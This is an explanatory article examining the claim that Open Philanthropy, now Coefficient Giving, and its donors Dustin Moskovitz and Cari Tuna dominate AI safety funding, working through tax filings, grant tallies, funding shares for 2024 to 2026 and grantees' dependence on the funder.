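# The claim that Open Philanthropy dominates AI safety funding

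## Who the funder is and what the claim can mean

AI safety is research, policy work and training meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Private donors paid for much of its early growth. The largest are a married couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Wall Street Journal reporter Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which relies on advice from Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

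People who follow the field often say that the couple, or Open Philanthropy, "dominates" AI safety funding. Some say it to call for more donors. Others mean it as an accusation that one couple's opinions have taken over the field and, through it, government policy. The evidence for these two claims differs greatly in quality. Knowing where the money comes from and who handles it along the way helps to tell them apart.

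### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

In 2010, Moskovitz and Tuna signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. They founded Good Ventures the next year and, according to Wikipedia's *Good Ventures*, aim to spend most or all of its money before they die. In April 2011 Tuna joined the board of GiveWell, a nonprofit that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them, mostly in global health. It and Good Ventures set up GiveWell Labs to look into causes with weaker evidence but larger possible payoffs. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017.

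This is why press accounts disagree about the organisation's age. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* dates its launch to 2011, while Fortune (2025) reports that Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Tuna founded it in 2017. Both dates are defensible, since the first counts from the first joint project and the second from the creation of the separate organisation.

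Many of Open Philanthropy's founders and early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. That background led them to AI early. Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grants in 2015, when few other philanthropists were in the field, according to Berger and Oehlsen in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. In 2016, its staff estimated at least a 10 percent chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by 2036. A funder that enters a nearly empty field has a large share of its funding from the start, without having displaced other funders.

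The new name reflects a change in whose money the organisation handles. Open Philanthropy began by directing one couple's fortune. By 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it was running several funds that pooled money from different donors, at first in global health and economic development. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes the renaming to a "growing multidonor orientation". It reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double what those donors gave the year before. The team working with outside donors grew from two people to ten.

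A grant from Coefficient Giving no longer necessarily comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, though in most cases it still will. The one-fifth from other donors covers every cause the organisation works on, from malaria to farm animals, so it doesn't measure their share of its AI safety funding. Most of the organisation's money is not for AI. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, with about half going to global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

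### What happens to a dollar

The money starts as shares. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, the annual form that American foundations file with the tax authority, shows $1.91 billion in gifts received in the year to June 2023. That year the foundation also sold publicly traded securities for $2.01 billion. Their original cost was only $235 million, so the taxable gain was about $1.8 billion, yet the foundation's books record a profit on asset sales of just $7 million. These figures would be consistent if the donor gave shares acquired long ago at a very low price and the foundation sold them soon afterwards, because the book profit is calculated from the shares' value on the day of the gift and the taxable gain from what the donor first paid. The shares were probably Facebook stock.

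The money can then go unspent for years. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* for 2013 to June 2024 add up to about $6.1 billion in gifts received and about $1.6 billion paid out for charitable purposes. At the end of that period, the foundation held $7.94 billion in assets. The couple have set aside far more for charity than grantees have received, and arguments about the couple's influence sometimes switch between the two sums.

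Good Ventures has almost nobody of its own to decide where its money should go. Its 2023 return lists Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, both unpaid and working an average of one hour a week each, and no employee who earned more than $50,000. Coefficient Giving's staff invite or receive proposals, investigate them and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays. The two organizations are not independent of each other, however. Siviq, a site that indexes tax returns, lists Tuna as president and director of both the foundation and Coefficient Giving's advisory company.

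One example is MATS, a grantee that trains newcomers to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, when it was a side project of some students around Stanford. The first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Kindora, a database of foundation grants, lists two payments from Good Ventures Foundation to MATS, of about $3.0 million and $1.5 million, towards the winter 2024–25 cohort alone.

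Sometimes there is one more step, regranting, in which the recipient is itself a fund and picks the final recipients. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists a payment of $4.93 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism for its Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. When that fund makes a grant to a small project, the fund's managers choose the project and part of the money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

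The difference is easiest to see outside AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures used to fund charities directly on GiveWell's recommendation, but will give GiveWell $2 billion in new malaria funding to grant independently. The money comes from the same place under both arrangements, but under the new one GiveWell approves each grant. Regranting therefore doesn't change the couple's share of funding, but it reduces their control over individual decisions. It can also cause double counting when a tally includes both funds.

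The couple also gives money outside the foundation, so its tax returns alone undercount their giving. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts their giving to date at over $4 billion, far more than those returns can account for. Tuna also heads a separate Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and Moskovitz is one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party, though no count of philanthropy includes his political donations.

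### The fortune and the Anthropic shares

Most of Moskovitz's wealth, which Fortune put at $20 billion in November 2025, comes from Facebook. He later co-founded Asana, which sells work management software, and stepped down as its chief executive in 2025. Critics focus on his early stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The stake was an investment, not a grant, and he also served as a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board.

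In September 2026 the critic Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), wrote that the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He also wrote that Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares and that they make up most of its portfolio.

A November 2025 Fortune article supports the $500 million figure. It reported that the couple had moved a stake of that size into a "nonprofit vehicle" that would reinvest the returns.

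The $7.7 billion figure has no such backing from a filing or an established newspaper, but it is about the right size. Anthropic's March 2025 funding round valued the company at $61.5 billion, so a $500 million stake at that price was about 0.8 percent. Sixteen months from early 2025 is the middle of 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) gives the valuation at the end of May. Bass may well have multiplied 0.8 percent by $965 billion to get $7.7 billion. This calculation ignores dilution. Each time Anthropic sells new shares, existing holders own a smaller fraction, so unless the couple bought more, the true figure was probably somewhat lower. The figure is also out of date. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market in November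 2026 worth $1.75 trillion, and the same undiluted fraction of that would be about $14 billion.

The holder of the shares has not been publicly identified. When the New York Times asked at the time of the stock market listing, a spokesman confirmed that the couple had moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so as not to profit from it personally, but declined to name the nonprofit. The newspaper described the stake's value only as "billions". *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts the story at length. The foundation's tax returns do not settle who holds the shares either. The latest one on ProPublica ends in June 2024, before the transfer, and Kindora's summary of a later return shows $10.1 billion in assets and does not mention Anthropic.

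Bass's statement that the shares are most of the foundation's portfolio also looks doubtful on its own numbers. The grants in the later return suggest that it covers the year ending June 2025, when the stake would still have been worth about $500 million. If the stake rose to $7.7 billion and the other assets stayed at about $9.6 billion, the shares would make up about 45 percent of the portfolio. At November's prices they could exceed half. But all of this assumes that Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares, which nobody has shown.

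Critics cite these shares and Anthropic's hiring of Karnofsky as evidence of a conflict of interest. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has responded to the general suspicion by saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

### Four readings of "dominates"

Read most literally, the claim is that more than half of the philanthropic money that went to AI safety in some year came from Good Ventures. Testing it requires a year, a definition of the field, and a decision on whether to count everything Coefficient Giving directs or only the couple's part. The Times calls Moskovitz the "biggest funder" of AI safety nonprofits, but that does not establish that he gave more than half. A donor who gave 40 percent would be the biggest by a wide margin if no one else gave more than 15 percent.

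A stronger version of the claim covers all spending on AI safety, including what AI companies pay their own safety staff and what governments spend on research and testing. The couple's contribution is the same but the total is larger, so their share is smaller. If a donor gives $60 of every $100 in philanthropy, and companies and governments together spend another $100, the donor's share falls from 60 percent to 30 percent, and the donor no longer provides most of the money. Company spending is hard to count because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing both safety work and product work.

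The claim can also mean that many organisations depend on the couple and would close or shrink badly if they stopped giving. That depends on how much of each organisation's budget traces back to Good Ventures (regrants included), how long its reserves would last, and whether another donor would step in. A funder's share of the field's money is weak evidence of this kind of dependence. A funder with a third of the money could be the sole support of a dozen small groups, while one with two-thirds might have no grantee that would close without it, if each had other backers and a year's savings.

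On the last reading, the claim is about control, meaning that the couple's views decide what researchers study, what the field believes and what governments do. No sum of money proves this by itself. Better evidence would be cases in which a research agenda or a law came out differently because of what the funder preferred. Berger and Oehlsen say that the organisation deliberately funds people who disagree with it and with each other. They cite two papers, both from groups it had funded, that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models help with biological attacks, and an essay contest whose top prize went to a paper that challenged the organisation's own thinking. The funder chose these examples itself, and a funder can welcome argument within limits it has set. Still, such examples bear more directly on the question of control than its share of funding does.

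One of the two readings about shares implies the other, because a donor who supplied most of all spending would necessarily supply most of the philanthropy. The reverse does not hold, and otherwise evidence for one reading does not establish another. Bass's post moves through three readings in a few lines. It calls Good Ventures the "overwhelming funder" of a network of organisations, infers that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could not afford to see Anthropic fail, and concludes that METR's judgement belongs to Anthropic. A grant total cannot establish the second claim, which requires METR's accounts, or the third, which requires an evaluation that was more lenient than it should have been.

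The couple's own record with AI companies shows that a large donation and a board seat don't always give a funder control. In 2017 they gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, and Karnofsky sat on its board until 2021. Moskovitz still fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business. He then helped to start Anthropic, and in November 2026, as its shares began trading, he told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". The comparison with AI safety nonprofits is limited, because a company with other investors can ignore a backer and a ten-person nonprofit probably can't.

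## What the grant data show

On any reasonable count, Coefficient Giving directed more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. It will probably do so again in 2026, by a smaller margin. It probably doesn't supply most of the money if the total includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, though nobody has good figures for that spending.

This section uses three outside counts. Stephen McAleese counted 2024 grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy and other funders, and estimated what the databases lacked. He included research on the risks of advanced AI and left out work on privacy, fairness and jobs. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists what thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects, is one of the thirteen. The *Bulletin* gives no grand total,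 so the totals below are sums of its rows. Nirit Weiss-Blatt published a map of the funding in October 2026. She researches tech culture and argues that this money has bought influence over AI policy.

| Count | Period | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2024 | $63.6M | $111.2M | 57% |
| Manifund | 2025 | $409M | $566M | 72% |
| Manifund, forecast | 2026 | $1B | $1.85B | 54% |
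| Weiss-Blatt | several years, with projections | $2.034B | $2.879B | 71% |

McAleese's total is not purely philanthropic, since it includes $10 million from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and $9.9 million from OpenAI. Without those two amounts, Open Philanthropy's share rises from 57 to 70 percent.

Weiss-Blatt's 71 percent and Manifund's 72 measure different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. Her map adds together past grants, transfers between organisations, and projections of future giving, so it can count regranted money twice, and the result isn't a share for any year. It is still a plausible order of magnitude for the field's whole history. *Announcing Trace* introduced a Manifund database of AI safety grants going back to 2003, which held $2.8 billion of grants in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by November. Manifund's *Trace* warns that AI assigned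 most of the cause labels and that some of the totals are guesses. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier count by Weiss-Blatt of just over $1 billion, in which Open Philanthropy was also the largest donor by a wide margin.

### Coefficient Giving's own totals

The funder, Coefficient Giving, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

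Manifund's figure for 2025, $409 million, is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million because it combines two public grant lists. One covers the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million), and the other covers a fund for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million), which may include grants unrelated to AI. Using the $351 million figure instead, the 2025 share is 69 percent.

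Manifund also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which made $7 million in grants in 2025. It has no 2025 figure for Astralis, a fund that pools money from European and other donors and gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If Astralis gave $20 million in 2025, the share falls to about 66 percent.

These figures are for Open Philanthropy, but the popular claim is usually about Moskovitz and Tuna. If other donors supplied a fifth of Open Philanthropy's AI money, as they did across all causes, the couple's share would be 52 percent. That is probably too low, because Manifund's figure comes from the public lists, and Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* explains that the public database generally omits grants the organisation advised for other donors. The claim therefore holds for 2025 in the most literal sense of "dominates", even with every adjustment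 made against it.

It is less clear whether Coefficient Giving's totals include governance and policy grants. It describes them as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which leaves policy out, but its other figures suggest that policy may be included. In its chief executive's letter, Coefficient Giving put technical safety alone at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the totals exclude governance, the remaining $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025 must have gone to security and fieldbuilding. But Open Philanthropy said in its review of 2024 that its information security work had lacked a clear owner for years, so nearly all of that $122 million would have to be fieldbuilding.

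The Navigating Transformative AI Fund covers governance and policy, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, and its published grants for 2025 come to only $27 million less than the total in question. The same announcement's example of growth is a grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and that Open Philanthropy had discussed under governance and policy. The totals therefore probably include at least some governance research. It is unclear whether they include grants to groups that advise legislators. If they don't, the funder's real spending is higher.

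### 2024: 78 percent or 22 percent

Open Philanthropy's own statements can produce very different shares for 2024. McAleese's table lists the funder at $63.6 million. Replacing that with the funder's own figure of $168 million, and leaving the rest of the table unchanged, raises the total to $215.6 million and the funder's share to 78 percent.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal for new donors, put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for the whole field, of which $168 million is 22 to 37 percent.

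The first figure is too high because it counts a wider range of grants for one funder than for the others. McAleese seems to have counted the grants that Open Philanthropy filed under AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists both technical and governance grants in that category, including $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford. The $168 million also includes courses, fellowships and career grants, which mostly came from a separate team. Some 2024 grants were probably also still unpublished when McAleese last updated his table in January 2025.

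His figures for other donors were also incomplete. He counted $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then distributed Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, whereas Manifund quotes the fund's own total of $41 million for 2024. He also left out Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors. Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so it moved at most about $30 million in 2024. Together, these corrections lower Open Philanthropy's share from 78 to about 61 percent. Including a few smaller funders that he omitted would lower it a little further.

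However, missing funders can't explain the climate comparison. For the field to have received $450–750 million in 2024, donors other than Open Philanthropy would have had to give $282–582 million. Manifund found only $157 million from all the other funders in its table a year later, even though Longview's giving had more than doubled by then. The comparison must either use a much wider definition of the field or be very loose.

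The estimate that Open Philanthropy's share is 22 to 37 percent is too low because it defines AI safety more broadly for the field than for the funder. The appeal's own examples of "AI safety and security" include tests of whether AI helps with biological attacks, cybersecurity benchmarks and think-tank research on chips. Adding university work on making AI reliable, or large foundations' grants on AI and elections, would quickly increase the field's total. But some of Open Philanthropy's spending outside the $168 million, such as its biosecurity grants, would then count too, so its share would be higher. The same appeal also describes Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, which would be an odd way to describe 22 percent. The best guess for 2024 is around 60 percent, and the climate comparison deserves little weight against it.

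### Why 2026 is close to half

Manifund forecasts that Coefficient Giving's share will fall from 72 to 54 percent even as its giving more than doubles, because all other funders together will go from $157 million to about $850 million. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It gave nothing in 2025 and is expected to give $250 million. Longview rises from $60 million to $200 million in the forecast, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, rises from $30 million to $100 million. Astralis is also expected to give $100 million.

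The figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview are the least certain in the table. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and an August edition of the bulletin forecast $350 million. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million and Longview gives only as much as it did in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share is 63 percent.

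Coefficient Giving's own forecasts have changed almost as much. In March 2026 its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September that giving was on track to nearly triple.

One grant makes up a good part of the increase. Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on mathematically rigorous ways to make AI systems do what people intend, received $160 million. That is slightly more than all the other funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be 53 percent without the conditional part and just under 50 percent without the whole grant.

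Most of the money in large grants like these also arrives over several years. Coefficient Giving announced a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million for October 2026, almost exactly a third. Counting commitments puts all $68 million in 2026, while counting payments probably puts only the first third in that year. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

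If the 2026 total included only the first year of the Epoch and Redwood grants and only the base of the Resolution grant, Coefficient Giving's figure would drop by about $130 million and its share to roughly 50 percent. This adjustment is somewhat unfair to Coefficient Giving, since payments on its older grants also fall in 2026 and other funders make multi-year commitments too. But Coefficient Giving is growing fast, and a fast-growing funder will always look larger when measured by commitments than by payments.

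Coefficient Giving's outside donors matter more to Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the funding in 2026 than in 2025. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, almost as much as Tallinn, and Manifund counts that money under the fund's name. Even with that money added to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, the couple's share would fall below half of the total if slightly more than a tenth of the billion came from other donors. Coefficient Giving hasn't published the fraction of its AI funding that comes from them. The claim that Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of the philanthropic money in 2026 is therefore about as likely to be false as true, though the claim that Coefficient Giving directs most of it is safer.

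Double counting matters less. Manifund acknowledges that some money appears in more than one of its rows. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and now makes small grants. Manifund expects BlueDot to give $11 million in 2026. Even if all of that came from Coefficient Giving, removing it would change the share by less than half a percentage point. Double counting is a bigger problem in totals that span many years and include every transfer, such as Weiss-Blatt's.

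Unpublished grants are a bigger source of error. At the start of November, Coefficient Giving's two public lists held $287 million of grants for 2026, less than it says it committed in August alone. The Resolution and Redwood grants were both missing. A 2026 total built from the database at that point would have missed most of the funder's giving. Other donors are no more open. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for a Longview fund, explains that Longview shares reports on its private funds with donors but not with the public, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects. Published figures for past years can also change. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total for its general catastrophic-risk fund fell by $12 million in two weeks in September 2026, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified grants.

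### Adding companies and governments

Checking the stronger version of the claim, that the couple pay for most AI safety work of every kind, requires figures for what companies and governments spend. No reliable current figure exists for either.

McAleese estimated what companies spend on safety some years ago. He multiplied the size of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company called Conjecture by average pay, then doubled the result to cover overheads. This gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million, which he thought was probably low because companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. Adding $32 million to his table for 2024 would lower Open Philanthropy's share from 57 to 44 percent. Also replacing his figure for Open Philanthropy with the funder's own $168 million would put the share at 68 percent, so the old estimate can't settle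 the question even for 2024.

On Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding would fall below half in 2025 if companies and governments spent about $250 million, and in 2026 if they spent only $150 million. The 2026 figure is small by the standards of the industry. Coefficient Giving says that people who work on safety at the big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. If each of them costs an employer $1 million, including computing, 150 people across the industry would be enough to reach that figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind almost certainly employ more than that between them, even on a strict definition of safety work.

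Companies' spending on outside research is easier to see, and some of it is large. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, a third of the 2026 threshold, though Nvidia set the value itself and is giving computing rather than cash. Older efforts were much smaller. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund totaling a little over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started in late 2023.

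The British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute, but that launch sum is a poor guide to what the institute spends now. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, has over £27 million, though not all of it is government money. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charitable funders, and nobody has published how much each put in. In the United States, two government research agencies run a programme called AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

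University research could add much more. McAleese cited a rough estimate that academia contributed about as much to AI safety as effective altruist donors did, even after heavily discounting loosely related work. The estimate depends almost entirely on the size of that discount.

The stronger claim is probably false for 2026 and was probably already false in 2025, mainly because of what AI companies pay their own staff. Coefficient Giving's share is probably below half, but how far below is unknown. For 2026, it would be about 43 percent if companies and governments spent $500 million, and about 26 percent if they spent $2 billion.

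## Why people in the field want more donors

People who work in AI safety usually call for more donors because they worry about the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. If the couple changed their minds or lost their fortune, many organisations might have no other source of funding. Work that doesn't appeal to the couple may also never get started. Open Philanthropy itself wants more donors. In October 2025, a month before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it published an appeal that called its share of the field's philanthropy "concentrated" and gave four reasons why other people's money would be especially useful.

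### What other donors can do that Good Ventures can't

Good Ventures is unwilling to fund some promising projects, such as, in the appeal's example, conservative groups that might do good work on AI policy. In policy work it also matters who the donor is. A charity that delivers services can use anyone's money equally well, but a right-of-centre think tank is better off with donors who are recognisably right of centre, and a group working on European policy is better off with European donors. For this reason, Open Philanthropy typically advised other AI donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money.

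Open Philanthropy also acknowledged in the appeal that it had been slow to act on its own view that more capable AI models made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small multi-donor fund started in 2023 by a former BlackRock portfolio manager, had been paying for some of that research in the meantime. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said the delay was largely due to a shortage of staff who could assess such grants. He added that when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were both excellent and ready to start.

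According to a tally of Open Philanthropy's public grants, 68 percent of its technical grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. This preference is defensible because companies and governments need such tests, but researchers with different kinds of projects had few other large funders to try.

The remaining reason, that the field has too little money, has weakened the most over time. Open Philanthropy wrote the appeal in a year when it committed less than half of what it expects to commit in 2026. Grantmakers may now be scarcer than money. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there are perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide. To give out $1 billion a year, each would have to place $17 million to $33 million on average. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that, for this reason, much of the new money might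 take years to spend.

A new donor can add money without adding independent judgement about which grants to make. Manifund counts 43 staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. Not all of them choose grants, but Coefficient Giving probably employs a large share of the world's AI safety grantmakers. If a new donor follows its advice, grantees depend less on the couple's money but still depend on the opinions of the couple's advisers.

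Open Philanthropy concluded that it could usually recommend outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding (the least valuable grants Good Ventures would still make). This is the funder's own judgement, and the appeal gives no calculation for it. The figure also covers only grants that its staff pick out for donors who ask, so it is weak evidence about outside donations in general. It may have changed since. Good Ventures' marginal grant has probably become less valuable as its AI budget has grown, which would raise the multiple, but other donors have presumably funded some of the best neglected projects, which would lower it.

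### How a cap on dependence works

Part of the multiple comes from limits that grantees set on their own funding. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any one source. When another donor gives to such a group, Good Ventures can give it more too.

Suppose a group will take at most half its budget from one donor, and other people give it $3 million. Good Ventures can then give up to $3 million, for a budget of $6 million, and could give another $1 million if the others did. In general, if the cap is a fraction *c* of the budget, Good Ventures can give at most *c*/(1 − *c*) times the outside money. The same $3 million from others would allow Good Ventures to give up to $1.5 million under a one-third cap and $12 million under an 80 percent cap.

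The extra dollar from Good Ventures would otherwise have gone to another grantee, so the value of the match depends on *v*, the good a dollar does at this group relative to Good Ventures' marginal grant. With a cap of one half, an outside dollar does *v* directly and moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth *v*, for a total of 2*v* − 1. If *v* is 1, the match adds nothing. For the cap alone to produce the funder's range of 2 to 5, *v* would have to be between 1.5 and 3. That's plausible for a strong organisation that can't accept more of the couple's money, but implausible for an average one.

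The cap makes a group less dependent on one donor, but it also makes the group more dependent on all the others. If the group with the $6 million budget loses a donor who gives $1 million, Good Ventures has to cut its own grant by $1 million to stay within the limit, and the group loses $2 million in total.

### What happened when Good Ventures withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several groups and kinds of work, including some right-of-centre policy groups, research on whether AI systems could be conscious, outreach to high-school students, and the rationalist community around the web forum LessWrong. This has been the closest thing to a test of whether grantees could survive without Good Ventures' money.

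Other donors slowly replaced part of the money lost when Good Ventures withdrew, and the best-known of the affected groups survived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, then funded by Tallinn, had planned to give $5–15 million in its 2024 round and gave over $19 million. One of that round's advisers guessed that groups in the areas Good Ventures had left could approach donors holding only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and that a project there had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to get funded. Macroscopic and Longview Philanthropy began funding work on AI consciousness, and Eleos AI, which works on the subject, has raised more than $2 million from funders such as these two. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, faced a serious shortfall but still runs the forum and a conference venue.

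Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, replied to complaints about the withdrawals late that year. He wrote that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI donors his team advised. Over the previous year, his team had also helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Those donors still turned down most of the team's recommendations.

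Muehlhauser may well be right about flexibility, but a refusal from a flexible donor with 60 percent of the money harms an applicant far more than a refusal from an inflexible donor with 2 percent, because it leaves only 40 percent of the money to apply for instead of 98 percent.

Muehlhauser and his critics also disagreed about right-of-centre work. He said that other donors had millions of dollars available for it, and that his team had searched for years and found few good projects. A critic replied that founders don't start such projects when they know the largest donor won't support them. There would be few applicants if either of them were right, so the number of applicants doesn't show who is.

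It is harder to establish whether many organisations would close without the couple, because that requires each group's accounts. The adviser to the 2024 round wrote that the groups Good Ventures did support often got 80 percent of their money from it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder. BlueDot Impact depends less on Coefficient Giving, whose $25.6 million grant is 36 percent of the $71 million that BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised in total. When Semafor asked whether safety organisations like Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, Berger said they "clearly would not". A good number of groups probably do depend on the couple, in the sense that they would shrink badly without their money. The 2024 withdrawals are some evidence against the stronger claim that most of these groups would disappear.

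### Where else a group can go

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, founded in 2019, has part-time recommenders judge applications, and donors then fund the grants. About 40 other people each have $400,000–500,000 for quick grants between rounds. The fund's judges are different from Coefficient Giving's, but its money is no longer fully separate, because Moskovitz is covering 46 percent of the grants recommended in its main 2026 round. A group's funding can therefore look more diversified than it is. If a group got half its budget from Good Ventures and half from this fund, 73 percent would come from Moskovitz, assuming the donors split its grant in the same proportion as the whole round.

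Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026 by the organisation behind LessWrong, addresses the problem that when several donors like the same project, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. On this platform they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one donor is giving $30 million and another $10 million, and both want a $1 million project, they pay $750,000 and $250,000. This rule is fair to small donors, but it doesn't reduce a grantee's dependence on a large one, who still pays for most of any project they both like. Donors see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, and they pay a 5 percent fee. The organisers expected the first round to distribute about $45 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the donors.

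Manifund's regranting programme spreads the decisions much further. It gives individuals, many of them researchers, budgets they can spend without a committee's approval. Manifund argues that their first $100,000 of grants will often be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know of projects nobody else has noticed. Its best example is Timaeus, a research group that four regrantors helped to start in August 2023 with $143,000. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if the early grant had been a stake in a start-up, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the whole programme had cost.

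This calculation measures success by how much Coefficient Giving later paid. It is good evidence that regrantors can find projects early that Coefficient Giving will want to fund, but it doesn't show whether they find good projects that Coefficient Giving would reject. The programme is also very small. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* puts the total at $5.1 million across 331 grants, about 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 alone.

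Longview Philanthropy comes closer to being a second Coefficient Giving. It has its own grantmakers and finds its own donors. It offers private funds to those who give over $100,000 and advice to those who give at least $1 million. The OpenAI Foundation is potentially much larger than either. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. But at the start of November the foundation had named only three people working on AI resilience, the programme that includes AI safety, and safety groups had no way to apply to it. It can also appoint OpenAI's board, which makes it an awkward source of money for anyone who wants to investigate OpenAI.

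### The Anthropic money

The largest new source of donations may be Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of shares. The company has put 5 percent of its stock, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November, into a public benefit fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion, and the company's match would add roughly $53 billion, both valued at a slightly higher share price. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's prospectus calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

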